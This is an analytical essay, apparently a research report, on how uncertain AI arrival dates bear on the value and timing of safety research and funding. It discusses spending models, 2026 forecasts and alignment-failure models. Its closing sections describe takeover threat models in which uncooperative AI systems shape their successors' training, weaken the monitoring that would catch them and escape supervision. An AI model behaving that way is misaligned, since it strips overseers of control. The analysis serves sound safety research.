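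The model assumes, however, that a funder can turn money into useful work immediately. Suppose every new researcher needs a year of training before contributing anything. Doubling the workforce then adds 3.6 points instead of 6.5 when the deadline is two years away, and 9.0 instead of 9.8 when it is ten years away. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note on preparing for advanced AI, reaches a similar conclusion. It places the best opportunities to reduce the risk of AI systems seizing control in scenarios where AI automates its own research within two to ten years. Within that range, experienced people who can start immediately have the most influence if automation comes early, while funders have more if it comes late, because new organisations and researchers take time to become useful.

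Each unit is also worth *less* under a short deadline if D is known to be out of reach. Suppose everyone agrees that the problem will take at least 10,000 researcher-years, with beliefs log-uniform from there to 1,000,000. With two years left, the total will reach only 4,000, or 6,000 if the flow doubles, so neither doubling the flow nor adding one researcher-year is worth anything. Even quadrupling the flow would only bring the total to 10,000, the bottom of the range. With ten years left, doubling the flow adds 13.2 percentage points and one researcher-year adds 0.0018.

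In both versions, a nearer deadline raises the value of a unit when the probability density of the difficulty D is higher at the smaller total. This is true throughout a log-uniform range, but not if D has a firm lower limit or if its most likely values are still far above that total.

### Steps that have to happen in order

So far, this report has treated 1,000 people working for one year as equivalent to 100 people working for ten. That is reasonable for a task people can divide, such as checking thousands of documents, but wrong for one in which each step needs the result of the step before. In an essay for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord compares such work to building a skyscraper, where builders need the structure of one storey before they can start the next.

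Soares, in *A note about differential technological development* (2022), gives a numerical version for AI alignment, the task of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. He supposes that alignment needs 1,000 researcher-years:

- 900 of them come in five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time.
- The other 100 form four pieces, each of which takes 25 years however many people join in.

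On these figures, 40 people could finish in 25 years, with 36 on the short pieces and four on the long ones, but even a million people could not finish in 24. If the deadline is 24 years away, doubling the flow any number of times is worth nothing.

Start dates also matter. With a deadline 26 years away, someone has to begin each of the long pieces within the first year. Four researchers who start then can make success possible, but the third year is too late, however many researchers start. A researcher-year adds the same amount to a count of total effort in either case.

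The example is deliberately simple, and nobody knows in advance how long the longest chain of steps will take. Call that time L. Success now requires both enough work and enough time, and if the two are independent,

chance of success = P(L ≤ T) × F(Z(T))

Suppose the chain has a 10% chance of fitting into two years and a 60% chance of fitting into ten. In the original example, doubling the flow then adds 0.65 points with the short deadline and 5.9 with the long one. One researcher-year adds 0.0004 points with the short deadline and 0.0008 with the long one, which reverses the earlier ranking. This happens whenever the chain is less than a third as likely to fit into two years as into ten, because the total at the later deadline is three times as large.

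People disagree about how long such chains are. Soares draws on the history of mathematics and physics, where he thinks fields advance when a new generation replaces a flawed set of concepts. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* objected that all his examples are theoretical, and that engineering is much easier to divide among many people, as rapid wartime technical progress shows. The reply was that alignment is not yet a well-specified engineering problem, though large teams could help once someone found the right framework. Ord was unsure how far ahead sequential work has to begin, but the examples he knew from the business literature suggested a couple of years at most, far less than Soares's 25 years.

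However, Ord warns that people who start early on a distant risk may choose the wrong risk or the wrong approach. He thinks it quite plausible that specific research done decades ahead has less than a tenth of the value it would have later. At a tenth of the value, a researcher-year in the ten-year example would add 0.00013 points instead of 0.0013. The case for starting early is therefore strongest for steps that are both slow and clearly necessary.

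Better tools can shorten the chain of steps that must be done in sequence. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to identify improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. But an accurate simulator of the production line would let them run many tests at once. In Trammell's model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing and recombining their work. Economists usually leave out this technology, and he says hardly anyone has studied its size. He suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem and time limit, to see when extra agents begin to duplicate one another's work.

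AI agents that can speed up the research might also arrive partway through a project. A comment on *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) describes a strategy of starting long-term research now so that AI agents can take it over in a couple of years. A project that would take people 20 years might then still meet a five-year deadline. The time saved depends on how much of the remaining work is thinking, which the agents can do faster, and how much is waiting for experiments, which they may not be able to shorten.

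### Bringing a solution forward

Asking whether people will *ever* solve a problem can hide the effect of extra work. Cotton-Barratt thinks people will probably solve a solvable research problem eventually, so he valued spending on fusion by how much sooner fusion would arrive. If other people supply 1,000 researcher-years annually regardless, one extra researcher-year brings the solution forward by a thousandth of a year, or about nine hours. This gain doesn't depend on D, as long as the flow is still 1,000 a year when the solution arrives. If the flow has grown to 5,000 by then, the gain is less than two hours.

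A sole funder, by contrast, can add a researcher-year now and take one away next year, so the total is ahead of schedule for only a year. In the example, the extra work has a 0.008% chance of producing the solution during that year, which would bring it forward by up to a year. The expected gain is about 40 minutes. For this reason, Cotton-Barratt's measure of neglectedness is one divided by the *stock* for a sole funder and one divided by the annual *flow* when others are also paying.

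The nine-hour figure holds only if the other funders don't react. Cotton-Barratt expects this to be roughly true in the very short term, but later an extra grant might attract other money or drive it away.

With a deadline on a known date, bringing the solution forward is worth either everything or nothing. If the deadline is 1 October, moving a solution from December to June saves the whole value, but moving it from June to the previous December saves none. An uncertain date removes this jump, as Cotton-Barratt has also pointed out. Suppose the deadline has a 10% chance of falling in a given year and is equally likely to fall on any day of it. Solving the problem at the end of June instead of the end of December then raises the chance of being in time by about 5 points. Postponing the deadline by six months would do the same. In general,

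gain ≈ chance per year that the deadline falls around then × years gained

This agrees with the deadline model. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next ten years, so that each year carries a 10% chance. In the researcher example, the solution has a 28.8% chance of arriving during those ten years. An extra researcher-year brings it forward by 0.001 years, and each year gained is worth 10 points. Multiplying the three gives 0.0029 points, the same as averaging the value of one researcher-year over all the possible deadlines. Doubling the flow adds 7.8 points, between the figures for two and ten years.

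Uncertainty about the deadline smooths the payoff only under conditions like those for an uncertain threshold. The possible deadlines must be spread widely compared with the time gained, and it must be plausible that a solution arrives among them. If the deadline will certainly fall within ten years and the solution is at least 15 years away, solving the problem six months sooner achieves nothing. It also achieves nothing if the solution is sure to arrive before the earliest possible deadline, unless some of its benefits begin immediately.

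### What a late solution is still worth

Some problems have a hard deadline, after which a solution is worthless. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of breaking a cipher to read a single message, using techniques that nobody expects to need again. If the message gives the time of tomorrow's attack, reading it the day after tomorrow is no use. Most research is closer to fusion power, which would go on producing benefits for as long as people used it. If fusion came ten years late, people would lose ten years of electricity from it but still benefit in later years.

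A soft deadline lies between the two, because a late solution keeps part of its value. For example, a town might build a flood wall meant to last 50 winters. If the wall isn't ready for the first winter, the town may suffer one serious flood, but the wall will still protect it for many years afterwards.

Let λ be the fraction of the value that a late solution keeps. If the problem will eventually be solved in any case, extra work before the deadline gains

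increase in the chance of being in time × (1 − λ)

If a late solution keeps 60% of its value, doubling the flow in the researcher example is worth 2.6% of the full value with a two-year deadline, instead of 6.5%, and 3.9% with a ten-year deadline, instead of 9.8%. Doubling the flow may also make a late solution arrive sooner, which would raise both figures. But if everyone would abandon the problem after missing the deadline, there will be no late solution, and the original 6.5% and 9.8% apply.

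Sometimes a solution loses value so gradually that no single date is the deadline. If it loses 20% of its remaining value each year, a six-month delay reduces that value by about 11%, whenever the delay occurs. The speed-up view is then more accurate, and a model with a single deadline would exaggerate the importance of work that finishes just before that date.

Ord uses a hard deadline to estimate the value of writing a book. He thinks a book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have a real impact. He also sees about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, will arrive within that time. If a late book is worthless, the project has 80% of the value it would have without the deadline. If a late book is worth half as much, the project has 90%. Ord describes plans that finish after transformative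 AI as likely to be "significantly disrupted", which suggests that 80% is cautious for some of them. He guesses that when a person's best option needs five to ten years to have an impact, it is still the best about half the time after accounting for the deadline, because the best option is often several times better than the runner-up.

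## When to spend before a deadline of unknown date

Ord's book is a project of fixed length, so the main question is whether it will finish in time. A foundation also has to choose its pace. Money it doesn't spend this year earns a return and can pay for more work later, unless the deadline comes first.

### Which work should come early

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord asked when people should do different kinds of work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. One reason he gives for waiting, mentioned in the previous section, is that people who start early may choose the wrong risk or approach. He calls this nearsightedness, because distant threats are hard to see clearly. Mainstream researchers might also have done the same work anyway.

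Other considerations favour an early start:

- Course setting means finding out that a movement is heading the wrong way and turning it round. The sooner this happens, the less effort people waste.
- Self-improvement covers lasting gains that need little upkeep, such as a degree or a better-run organisation. Early gains are useful for longer.
- Growth turns labour now into more labour later. Ord thought an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work, though growing too fast might change a movement's values or make it collapse.
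- Serial depth is the skyscraper problem from the previous section, and the consideration Ord was least certain about.

He concluded that people should begin with course setting and building general-purpose resources, such as money, supporters and political influence, and leave most specialised research until later. Experts surveyed at the time gave a median date of 2040 for human-level AI, so he thought most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is real or gives a new field academic credibility. One commenter made a broader case for early research, arguing that a movement needs real research to grow around because talking about research mostly attracts people who like to talk about it.

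Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, puts more weight on early work of all kinds because nobody knows when each risk will arrive, extra work has diminishing returns, and more people will probably join later. He also argues that people may be neglecting scenarios in which AI comes soon, which deserve attention now even if they are unlikely, because nobody will have time to prepare for them later.

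In the earlier example with two equally likely deadlines, a researcher-year completed now counts whether the deadline is two years away or ten, and adds 0.0027 percentage points to the chance of success on average. A researcher-year completed in five years counts only if the deadline is the later one, and adds 0.0007 points on average. Waiting is therefore better only if it makes the same money or labour more than four times as productive. If nearsightedness cuts the value of early research to a tenth, as Ord thought plausible, waiting is better. An investment return of 32% a year for five years would also be enough, but the stock market's usual few per cent would not.

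### Unknown difficulty and an unknown date

Michael Dickens built a model in which both the deadline and the amount of safety research needed are uncertain. Each follows a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The deadline is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work. AGI plays the same role in these models as transformative AI. Once a decade, a group of donors decides how much of its capital to spend on research and invests the rest.

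If the donors have paid for enough research when AI arrives, humanity survives and they benefit from whatever money they have left. Otherwise everyone dies. The best plan maximises the sum, over all decades t, of

P(AI arrives in decade t) × P(D ≤ Z_t) × ln(M_t)

Here D is the difficulty, Z_t is the total research done by time t, and M_t is the money left. Spending raises Z_t and lowers M_t.

If the median arrival date for AI is 2050, the donors should spend little at first and then about 3% of their capital a year in the decades around the median. If the median is ten years away, they should spend 5% a year in the first decade and 1–2% a year after that if AI hasn't arrived. If the median is a century away, they should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year.

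These rates are low partly because leftover money has value in the model. In an earlier version where it had none, the best plan was to spend a much larger share each decade, and sometimes everything at once. Dickens also assumes that donors can turn any amount of money into research instantly, which makes waiting look better than it is. He calls it a toy model and mainly trusts its general conclusion that donors should spend faster when the deadline is nearer.

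When a reader asked about labour instead of money, Dickens tried an example in which the field had 1% of the labour it needed and could grow by 20% a year through recruitment. With a 2050 median, the best plan was for everyone to work on recruitment until 2050 and for about 30% of each decade's labour to move into research after that. This plan is an extreme form of Ord's ordering, and a field that followed it would have done no new research if AI arrived in 2045.

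### Research, influence and preparedness

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, drop the assumption of instant conversion. A single funder controls all the money set aside for AI risk and tries to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Each year it divides its spending between research, which includes technical knowledge and skilled people, and influence over the developers of AI. With Cook's estimates for the main inputs, the three stocks change as follows:

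- yearly change in money = r × M − x_R − x_I
- yearly change in research = x_R^0.3 − 0.03 × R
- yearly change in influence = x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 × c − 0.25 × I

M, R and I are the stocks of money, research and influence, and x_R and x_I are the sums spent on research and influence that year. The return on money, r, starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%. Research goes out of date slowly, but influence has a half-life of about 2.8 years. Influence also becomes more expensive as competitors arrive, so c, the influence that a dollar buys, falls from 1 in 2015 to 0.6 in 2022 and eventually to 0.02.

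The exponent of 0.3 means that doubling a year's research budget raises that year's output by only 23%. Spending $100 million a year for ten years therefore produces five times as much research as spending $1 billion in one year. Dickens's donors could wait and catch up, but this funder would get much less research from the same money if it waited and spent it in a rush.

Research and influence combine into preparedness:

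preparedness = [γ × R^0.3 + (1 − γ) × I^0.3]^(1/0.3)

The weight γ sets the relative importance of research. Under this formula, more research can partly make up for a lack of influence. Preparedness then determines the chance of success through an S-shaped success curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−l × (preparedness − S₀)))

S₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance of success, and l sets how steep the curve is. Finally, the model multiplies the chance of success in each year by the probability that AI arrives in that year, discounts the result by 2% a year for other catastrophes, and adds up the results for all years. A computer searches for the spending plan that maximizes this total, but doesn't always find it. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook says he sometimes spent no more than five minutes on one.

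The success curve depends on the problem's difficulty. If AI had arrived in 2022, the chance of success would have been 25% for an easy problem, 10% for a medium one and 4% for a hard one. The curve is also flatter for harder problems. By the formula, the funder needs another 5.5 units of preparedness for an even chance on the easy problem, 22 on the medium one and 64 on the hard one.

The table shows the best average spending for 2022–2030, as a yearly percentage of the funder's money.

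| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Elsewhere, Cook and Corlouer give rates between 6% and 9% for the hard problem with the two later dates. All these rates exceed the 3% or less that they estimate funders were spending at the time.

If a problem is harder, a funder should spend faster if AI is likely by 2030 and slower if AI is likely decades later. This is probably because a funder facing a hard problem starts on the flat part of the curve, where a little more preparedness barely helps. If there is time, the funder can let its money grow and reach the steep part later. With a 2030 median, AI will probably arrive before the savings have grown much.

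Getting the schedule right matters more when the deadline is near. For the medium problem with a 2030 median, the best plan raises the discounted chance of success by at least 39% in relative terms compared with spending a constant 4% a year, so a 20% chance would become about 28%. For the hard problem with a 2050 median, the gain is only 1.6%.

These results assume that AI arrives without warning. If the funder gets six months' warning and can spend 10% of its remaining money in that time, the discounted chance of success rises by 36%. If it gets a year's warning and can spend 20%, the chance rises by 56%. The funder can't spend everything because some of the money is tied up, transactions take time and the warning might be false.

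Cook and Corlouer built a second model for resources such as skills, people and trust, which grow if left alone but which a group can use up in a burst of direct work. With a 2030 median, the group should use 5–10% of these resources each year. With the later medians, it should use no more than about 3% a year at first and save its largest efforts for the period when AI is likely to appear.

### What doubling the starting money achieves

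Cook and Corlouer report how the discounted chance of success changes when the funder starts with more or less than $4 billion. Their figures can be used to calculate the tractability of a single problem at different budgets. The gains are in percentage points, averaged over the budget increase from the row above.

| Starting money | Discounted chance of success | Gain per doubling | Gain per extra $1 million |
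|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | 3.1% | – | – |
| $40 million | 4.4% | 0.4 | 0.036 |
| $400 million | 9.2% | 1.4 | 0.013 |
| $2 billion | 21.9% | 5.5 | 0.0079 |
| $4 billion | 31.7% | 9.8 | 0.0049 |
| $40 billion | 66.8% | 10.6 | 0.0010 |

Tractability rises about 25-fold between the second row and the fifth, and their figure for $6 billion implies that it peaks at about 12 points per doubling, just above the actual budget. In the model, a hundredfold increase in spending from $40 million to $4 billion adds 27 points. An analyst who measured tractability at $40 million and assumed logarithmic returns would expect the increase to add less than 3.

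However, each extra dollar still does less good than the one before. The gain per $1 million falls about sevenfold between the second row and the fifth, whereas with logarithmic returns it would fall about 185-fold. Greater neglectedness still means that extra money does more good here, but dividing by the amount already spent greatly exaggerates how much more.

Even the funder with $4 million inherits the research and influence that earlier donors bought, which Cook and Corlouer estimate cost $365 million. The first rows therefore don't describe a brand-new field, which might have an even longer flat stretch.

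### An error and some outdated inputs

Philip Trammell, the economist who wrote about the robot factory, reviewed the model and thought it was largely on the right track for someone who controls the whole AI safety budget. A funder who controls only part of it has to consider how others will respond, which makes the problem a game and much harder to solve. Trammell's own work treats it as a simple game, which partly explains why he reached different conclusions about when to spend. Cook replied that treating the main funders as one was a reasonable approximation because they share a goal. He had started the project with a narrower field in mind, preventing AI-caused suffering on a vast scale, which had essentially one large funder.

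Trammell also found mistakes that he thought made the numerical conclusions unreliable. One is that the answer depends on the units used for money, which it shouldn't. Cook expects last-minute research money to achieve little, so he lowers the exponent on research spending from 0.3 to 0.05 once the warning has come. Suppose the funder spends $800 million a year on research. Counted in millions, 800^0.3 is 7.4 and 800^0.05 is 1.4, so these terms make money about five times as productive before the warning as after it. Counted in billions, 0.8^0.3 is 0.94 and 0.8^0.05 is 0.99, so they make money slightly more productive after the warning.

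Cook pointed out that the main results include no spending after a warning, and that counting in millions keeps the effect in the intended direction. He planned to use one exponent throughout and multiply it by a factor for the warning period. His defence covers the table of spending rates, but the gains of 36% and 56% depend on spending after a warning, so they are best read as a sign that a warning could be very valuable.

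Several inputs are also out of date. The 2022 forecast had a median arrival date of 2040, and forecasters now expect AGI much sooner. Of the $32.3 billion that Cook counted as belonging to effective altruists, $17 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed weeks after the post appeared. Without his money, Cook's method gives about $2.3 billion for AI safety instead of $4.8 billion, which Cook had rounded down to $4 billion, and the movement's past growth comes to about 7% a year instead of about 20%. But Forethought expects the AI safety community to be fairly rich if AI arrives soon, because the community has invested in AI companies.

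Correcting for an earlier deadline raises the best spending rate, while correcting for slower growth and a smaller fund lowers it. A month after the original post, Cook added a simulation that draws nearly all the inputs at random from wide ranges. The best constant rate was 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. The simulation uses the same exponent before and after a warning, so it should avoid the units problem, but Cook ran few samples and called the results preliminary. The best constant rate overlaps with Dickens's 3–5%, and the 35% at the top of the original range looks much less secure.

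### Betting on an early or a late deadline

Cook later estimated the value of a better forecast by comparing a funder sure of a short AI forecast (median 2027) with one sure of a medium forecast (median 2039). If the short forecast is right, planning for the medium one gives a discounted chance of success of 17.8%, compared with 21.3% for the best plan. If the medium forecast is right, planning for the short one gives 12.7% instead of 17.2%. Wrongly expecting AI soon is the worse mistake in this example, because the funder spends money that could have grown. Smaller errors matter little, since moving from 40% to 60% confidence in the short forecast hardly changes the best plan.

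Cook and Corlouer find that it is only occasionally right to plan for a late deadline while expecting an early one, on the grounds that nothing useful can be done in time. This requires a low chance of success now, a steep part of the curve that can be reached in a few decades, and a low discount rate. Influence must also be unimportant or stay fairly cheap. Planning for an early deadline while expecting a late one makes sense when influence is essential and quickly becomes expensive or fades, because it can be bought cheaply only now.

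In "Broad Timelines", Ord argues against planning around a single date. His own 80% interval for transformative AI runs from three years to a hundred. He recommends hedging by putting somewhat more effort into early scenarios than their probability alone justifies, because the world is least prepared for them. He thinks governments do too little of this, while people already working on AI safety may do too much. If transformative AI comes late, today's leading companies and governments may no longer lead, so he advises against tailoring every plan to them. He also advises against making claims that would discredit the field if nothing happened for ten years.

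In a reply, the EA Forum author tlevin accepts the wide distribution but weights each period by how much one person's work could change the outcome. The example is a two-year master's degree that starts in January 2027 and makes someone 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033 and later work is ignored, the student works for five years at 1.4 times the impact, which gives the same total as seven years without the degree.

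The reply then uses the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimates of when the most important decisions about AI will happen: 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. With these shares as weights, the degree scores slightly higher, at 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63 compared with 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 without it. But tlevin thinks work before 2029 has three times the usual leverage, because fewer people are doing it and they know which companies and governments to target, and gives work after 2036 a third of the usual leverage. Adjusting for leverage changes the shares to 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. The degree then scores 1.4 × (24 + 19) = 60, compared with 44 + 24 + 19 = 87 without it.

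The conclusion depends almost entirely on the threefold multiplier. The degree is the better choice on these figures unless work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the usual leverage. tlevin adapted the multiplier from a survey that asked a slightly different question, and says it could be totally wrong.

Forethought also considers how valuable the future would be if people prevented AI from seizing control. Its two authors estimate that this value is 29% or 54% higher if AI automates its own research by 2035 instead of 2027, mainly because a sudden early transition is more likely to let a few people take power. Reducing the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario is therefore worth as much as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. They also put the value higher in 2035 than in 2045, when they expect authoritarian countries to have more influence, but say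 they could easily have ranked the scenarios differently on another day. For work that improves the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, they tentatively favour planning for 2045, because the world is more likely to have avoided an AI takeover in that scenario.

Toby Ord wants governments and the AI safety community to make sure that somebody is preparing for each period when AGI might plausibly arrive, while individuals specialise in what they are well placed to do, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), a summary of an 80,000 Hours interview. He accepts that the risk of finishing too late could halve the expected value of a five-year project, but thinks this hardly matters if the project would otherwise do at least ten times as much good as the alternative. His examples include the research field of AI governance and Giving What We Can, a group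 he co-founded in 2009 that encourages people to give to effective charities and now has more than 10,000 members. Both are successes chosen in hindsight, so the average new organisation or field probably has a much smaller advantage over short-term work.

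## The deadline for AI alignment

The spending models in the previous section give AGI a single arrival date. But AI could automate research and become able to take control of the world in different years, and spread through the economy later still. Alignment research finished in time for one of these events may be too late for another. Forecasts made in 2026 put the events anywhere from 2027 to the 2040s or later.

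### Which event counts

The AI blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists six kinds of event that people have in mind when they talk about AI timelines, from the first system with some capability to human extinction. For alignment, the true deadline is what thezvi calls the point of no return, when human decisions can no longer change how things turn out. People might not recognise that point when it came, so forecasters mostly predict capabilities instead:

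- An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A superhuman AI researcher is one that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.
- A top-expert-dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, so it could do any office job.
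- Transformative AI, as Ord uses the term, could take over the world if it wanted to, and has made science and technology advance twice as fast as before.

The first three definitions come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Ord gave his in a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, where he called transformative AI "the deadline for alignment".

Wide deployment could come much later. Ord compares a superintelligent system fresh from a data centre to a brilliant new graduate, who might be the best applicant for any entry-level job but couldn't yet run Apple. He thinks gaining the experience needed for senior jobs could take six months to 20 years, depending on the job. If such a system existed at the end of 2027, it might reach senior level in some jobs by mid-2028 and in others not until 2047.

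The deadline for alignment depends on which failure one wants to prevent. If a company hands its research to a misaligned AI, the AI may pass its flaws on to its successors, so alignment methods have to be ready before the first superhuman AI researcher. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, worry most about this failure and think companies are not on track to align such a system. To prevent a sudden seizure of power, the methods have to be ready before an AI is capable of one. To prevent millions of AI systems in offices and governments from slowly escaping supervision, they may not be needed until those systems are widely deployed.

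The choice of event also changes the estimate of tractability. In the earlier example, a field adds 1,000 researcher-years a year to a stock of 2,000. If the deadline is one year away, doubling the flow adds 4.6 percentage points to the chance of success, and one extra researcher-year adds 0.0054. If the deadline is in mid-2038, about 11.5 years away, doubling the flow adds 9.9 points and one extra researcher-year adds 0.0012. So if two people disagree only about which event matters, the one with the later deadline could value a doubling about twice as highly as the other does, and an extra researcher-year less than a quarter as highly.

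### Forecasts made in 2026

The forecasts by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead in the table come from three updates by their group, the AI Futures Project: the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a second update in August, and the November post by Lifland and his colleagues.

| Month | Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median of mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
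| July | Ord | Transformative AI | Median of 2038 |
| August | Halstead | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| August | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| November | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely to arrive in 2027 |
| November | Lifland and colleagues | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| November | thezvi | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |

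The group's August and November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so they describe the deadline people would face without a pause. Some people think trouble could come even sooner. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, as seeing "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. According to the magazine, most people in AI safety still think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

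The biggest single reason for the November change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that its models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast was plausible. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the rate had risen 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

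METR attributed very roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of this happening by November. Their simple extrapolations now put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. The methods agree fairly well, but several of them rely on figures from the same company.

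One reason to be cautious about these dates is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists some of METR's own caveats, including that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real progress, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. OpenAI published richer data later in November and found only a small speed-up on a similar measure. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* notes that the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or METR's benchmark trend implied.

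The forecasters' own dates are also unstable. In August, the AI Futures Project judged that AI was advancing at 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

Much of the gap between 2027 and 2038 depends on what AI research requires. Ord thinks explosive progress is possible if small tweaks to current systems are enough, because AI may be able to find those by trial and error. If progress needs rare creative ideas, he sees no sign yet that AI can produce them. He can't rule out transformative AI within nine months, and thezvi, who takes 2027 much more seriously, still rejects any plan that fails if the crucial events come later.

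### Whether one failure is final

On one view, alignment is a pure threshold problem, in which research is worth nothing if it falls short or comes too late. An AI that can overpower people can also stop them from repairing it or switching it off, so the methods have to work the first time. Dickens models the problem this way, assuming that everyone dies if AI arrives before researchers have done enough.

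The opposing view is that companies build a long series of systems and can learn from the flaws in the weaker ones. Each improvement in training or monitoring then removes some of the risk. A simple formula shows how far the two views conflict. Suppose each generation of AI has a probability p of a dangerous flaw, people catch and correct a fraction c of such flaws, and any flaw they miss is fatal. Over n generations,

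chance of avoiding disaster = [1 − p × (1 − c)]^n

If each of ten generations of AI systems has a 10% chance of a flaw, and flaws cannot be corrected, the chance of avoiding disaster is 35%. Halving the chance of a flaw in each generation raises the chance of avoiding disaster to 60%. Partial progress is therefore valuable even when every failure is final. The payoff from research is all-or-nothing only if research leaves the chance of a flaw almost unchanged until a breakthrough arrives.

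If people can correct 90% of flaws, the chance of avoiding disaster is 90% even if p doesn't improve. But correction probably becomes harder as systems become more capable than the people checking them. If people catch 90% of flaws in the first nine generations and none in the tenth, the chance is 82%, and the tenth generation accounts for just over half of the remaining risk. Someone can believe both that early errors are correctable and that an error in the last generation is not.

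EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, develops a more detailed version of the gradual view in *Dynamical models of AI governability*. Its model tracks the AI labour used to build new AI systems. Labour is cooperative if it helps make later systems easier to oversee and correct, and uncooperative if it helps make them harder to oversee and correct. The model counts individual tasks because a system that behaves badly in 5% of its work can't be classed simply as aligned or misaligned.

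The uncooperative share starts at 5%. It grows when people or cooperative systems produce uncooperative behaviour by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage, and when uncooperative systems shape the training of their successors. It shrinks when monitoring finds bad behaviour and someone fixes the cause. With EleutherAI's central estimates, the share settles at about 25%. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk, though it admits this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. When it draws the uncertain inputs at random, 35% of simulated futures end well.

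In this model, the outcome doesn't depend on a single handover of power to AI. Under the central assumptions, the uncooperative share passes 10% about 1.4 years after AI contributes as much to AI development as people do, but nothing special happens at parity. Small differences in the inputs can still lead to very different outcomes, because uncooperative systems weaken the monitoring that would have caught them. The share stays below 10% under somewhat better assumptions, while somewhat worse ones lead to complete takeover.

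As EleutherAI acknowledges, the decline is smooth partly because the model assumes a constant leakage rate. A sudden jump in leakage would cause a sudden failure. *AI 2027* describes such a jump, in which one generation of AI is flawed but not hostile and the next works against its developers. The model therefore shows that alignment could fail gradually, but not whether a more capable AI would suddenly change its behaviour.

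It also assumes that all misbehaviour could spread to later systems, which is not true today. If only a tenth spreads, the uncooperative share ends up at about 1.5%, and the problem is much easier.

### A bar that rises

EleutherAI estimates that about three times as much monitoring would keep the uncooperative share below 10% on the central path. That is 1.6 doublings, so the first doubling would reduce the share but leave it above 10%. An analyst who counts only safe outcomes would give this doubling a tractability of zero, while one who counts the reduction in bad behaviour would give it a tractability above zero. Fixing known problems faster is less effective, because people can fix only what they have found. The speed would have to increase sixfold to get the share below 10%, and no increase could get it below about 8%.

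These multiples are relative to total investment in AI development. If that investment doubles in the meantime, tripling the relative effort on monitoring means spending six times as much. The threshold rises because each expansion of AI creates new ways for things to go wrong, even if no system tries to hide anything. Checking an assistant that does a few well-defined tasks is fairly easy, but checking an automated research laboratory is not. In EleutherAI's model,

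share of bad behaviour that monitoring covers = m / (m + e)

Here m is the stock of monitoring and e is the stock of ways to escape it, whether deliberate or due to complexity. The central estimate is that monitoring covers half of bad behaviour today. If m stayed constant while e grew in proportion to AI labour, coverage would fall to 33% after one doubling, 20% after two and 11% after three. At EleutherAI's estimate of 2.4 doublings a year, three doublings would take 15 months. In practice m grows too, partly because cooperative AI systems help to build it, so the outcome depends on which stock grows faster.

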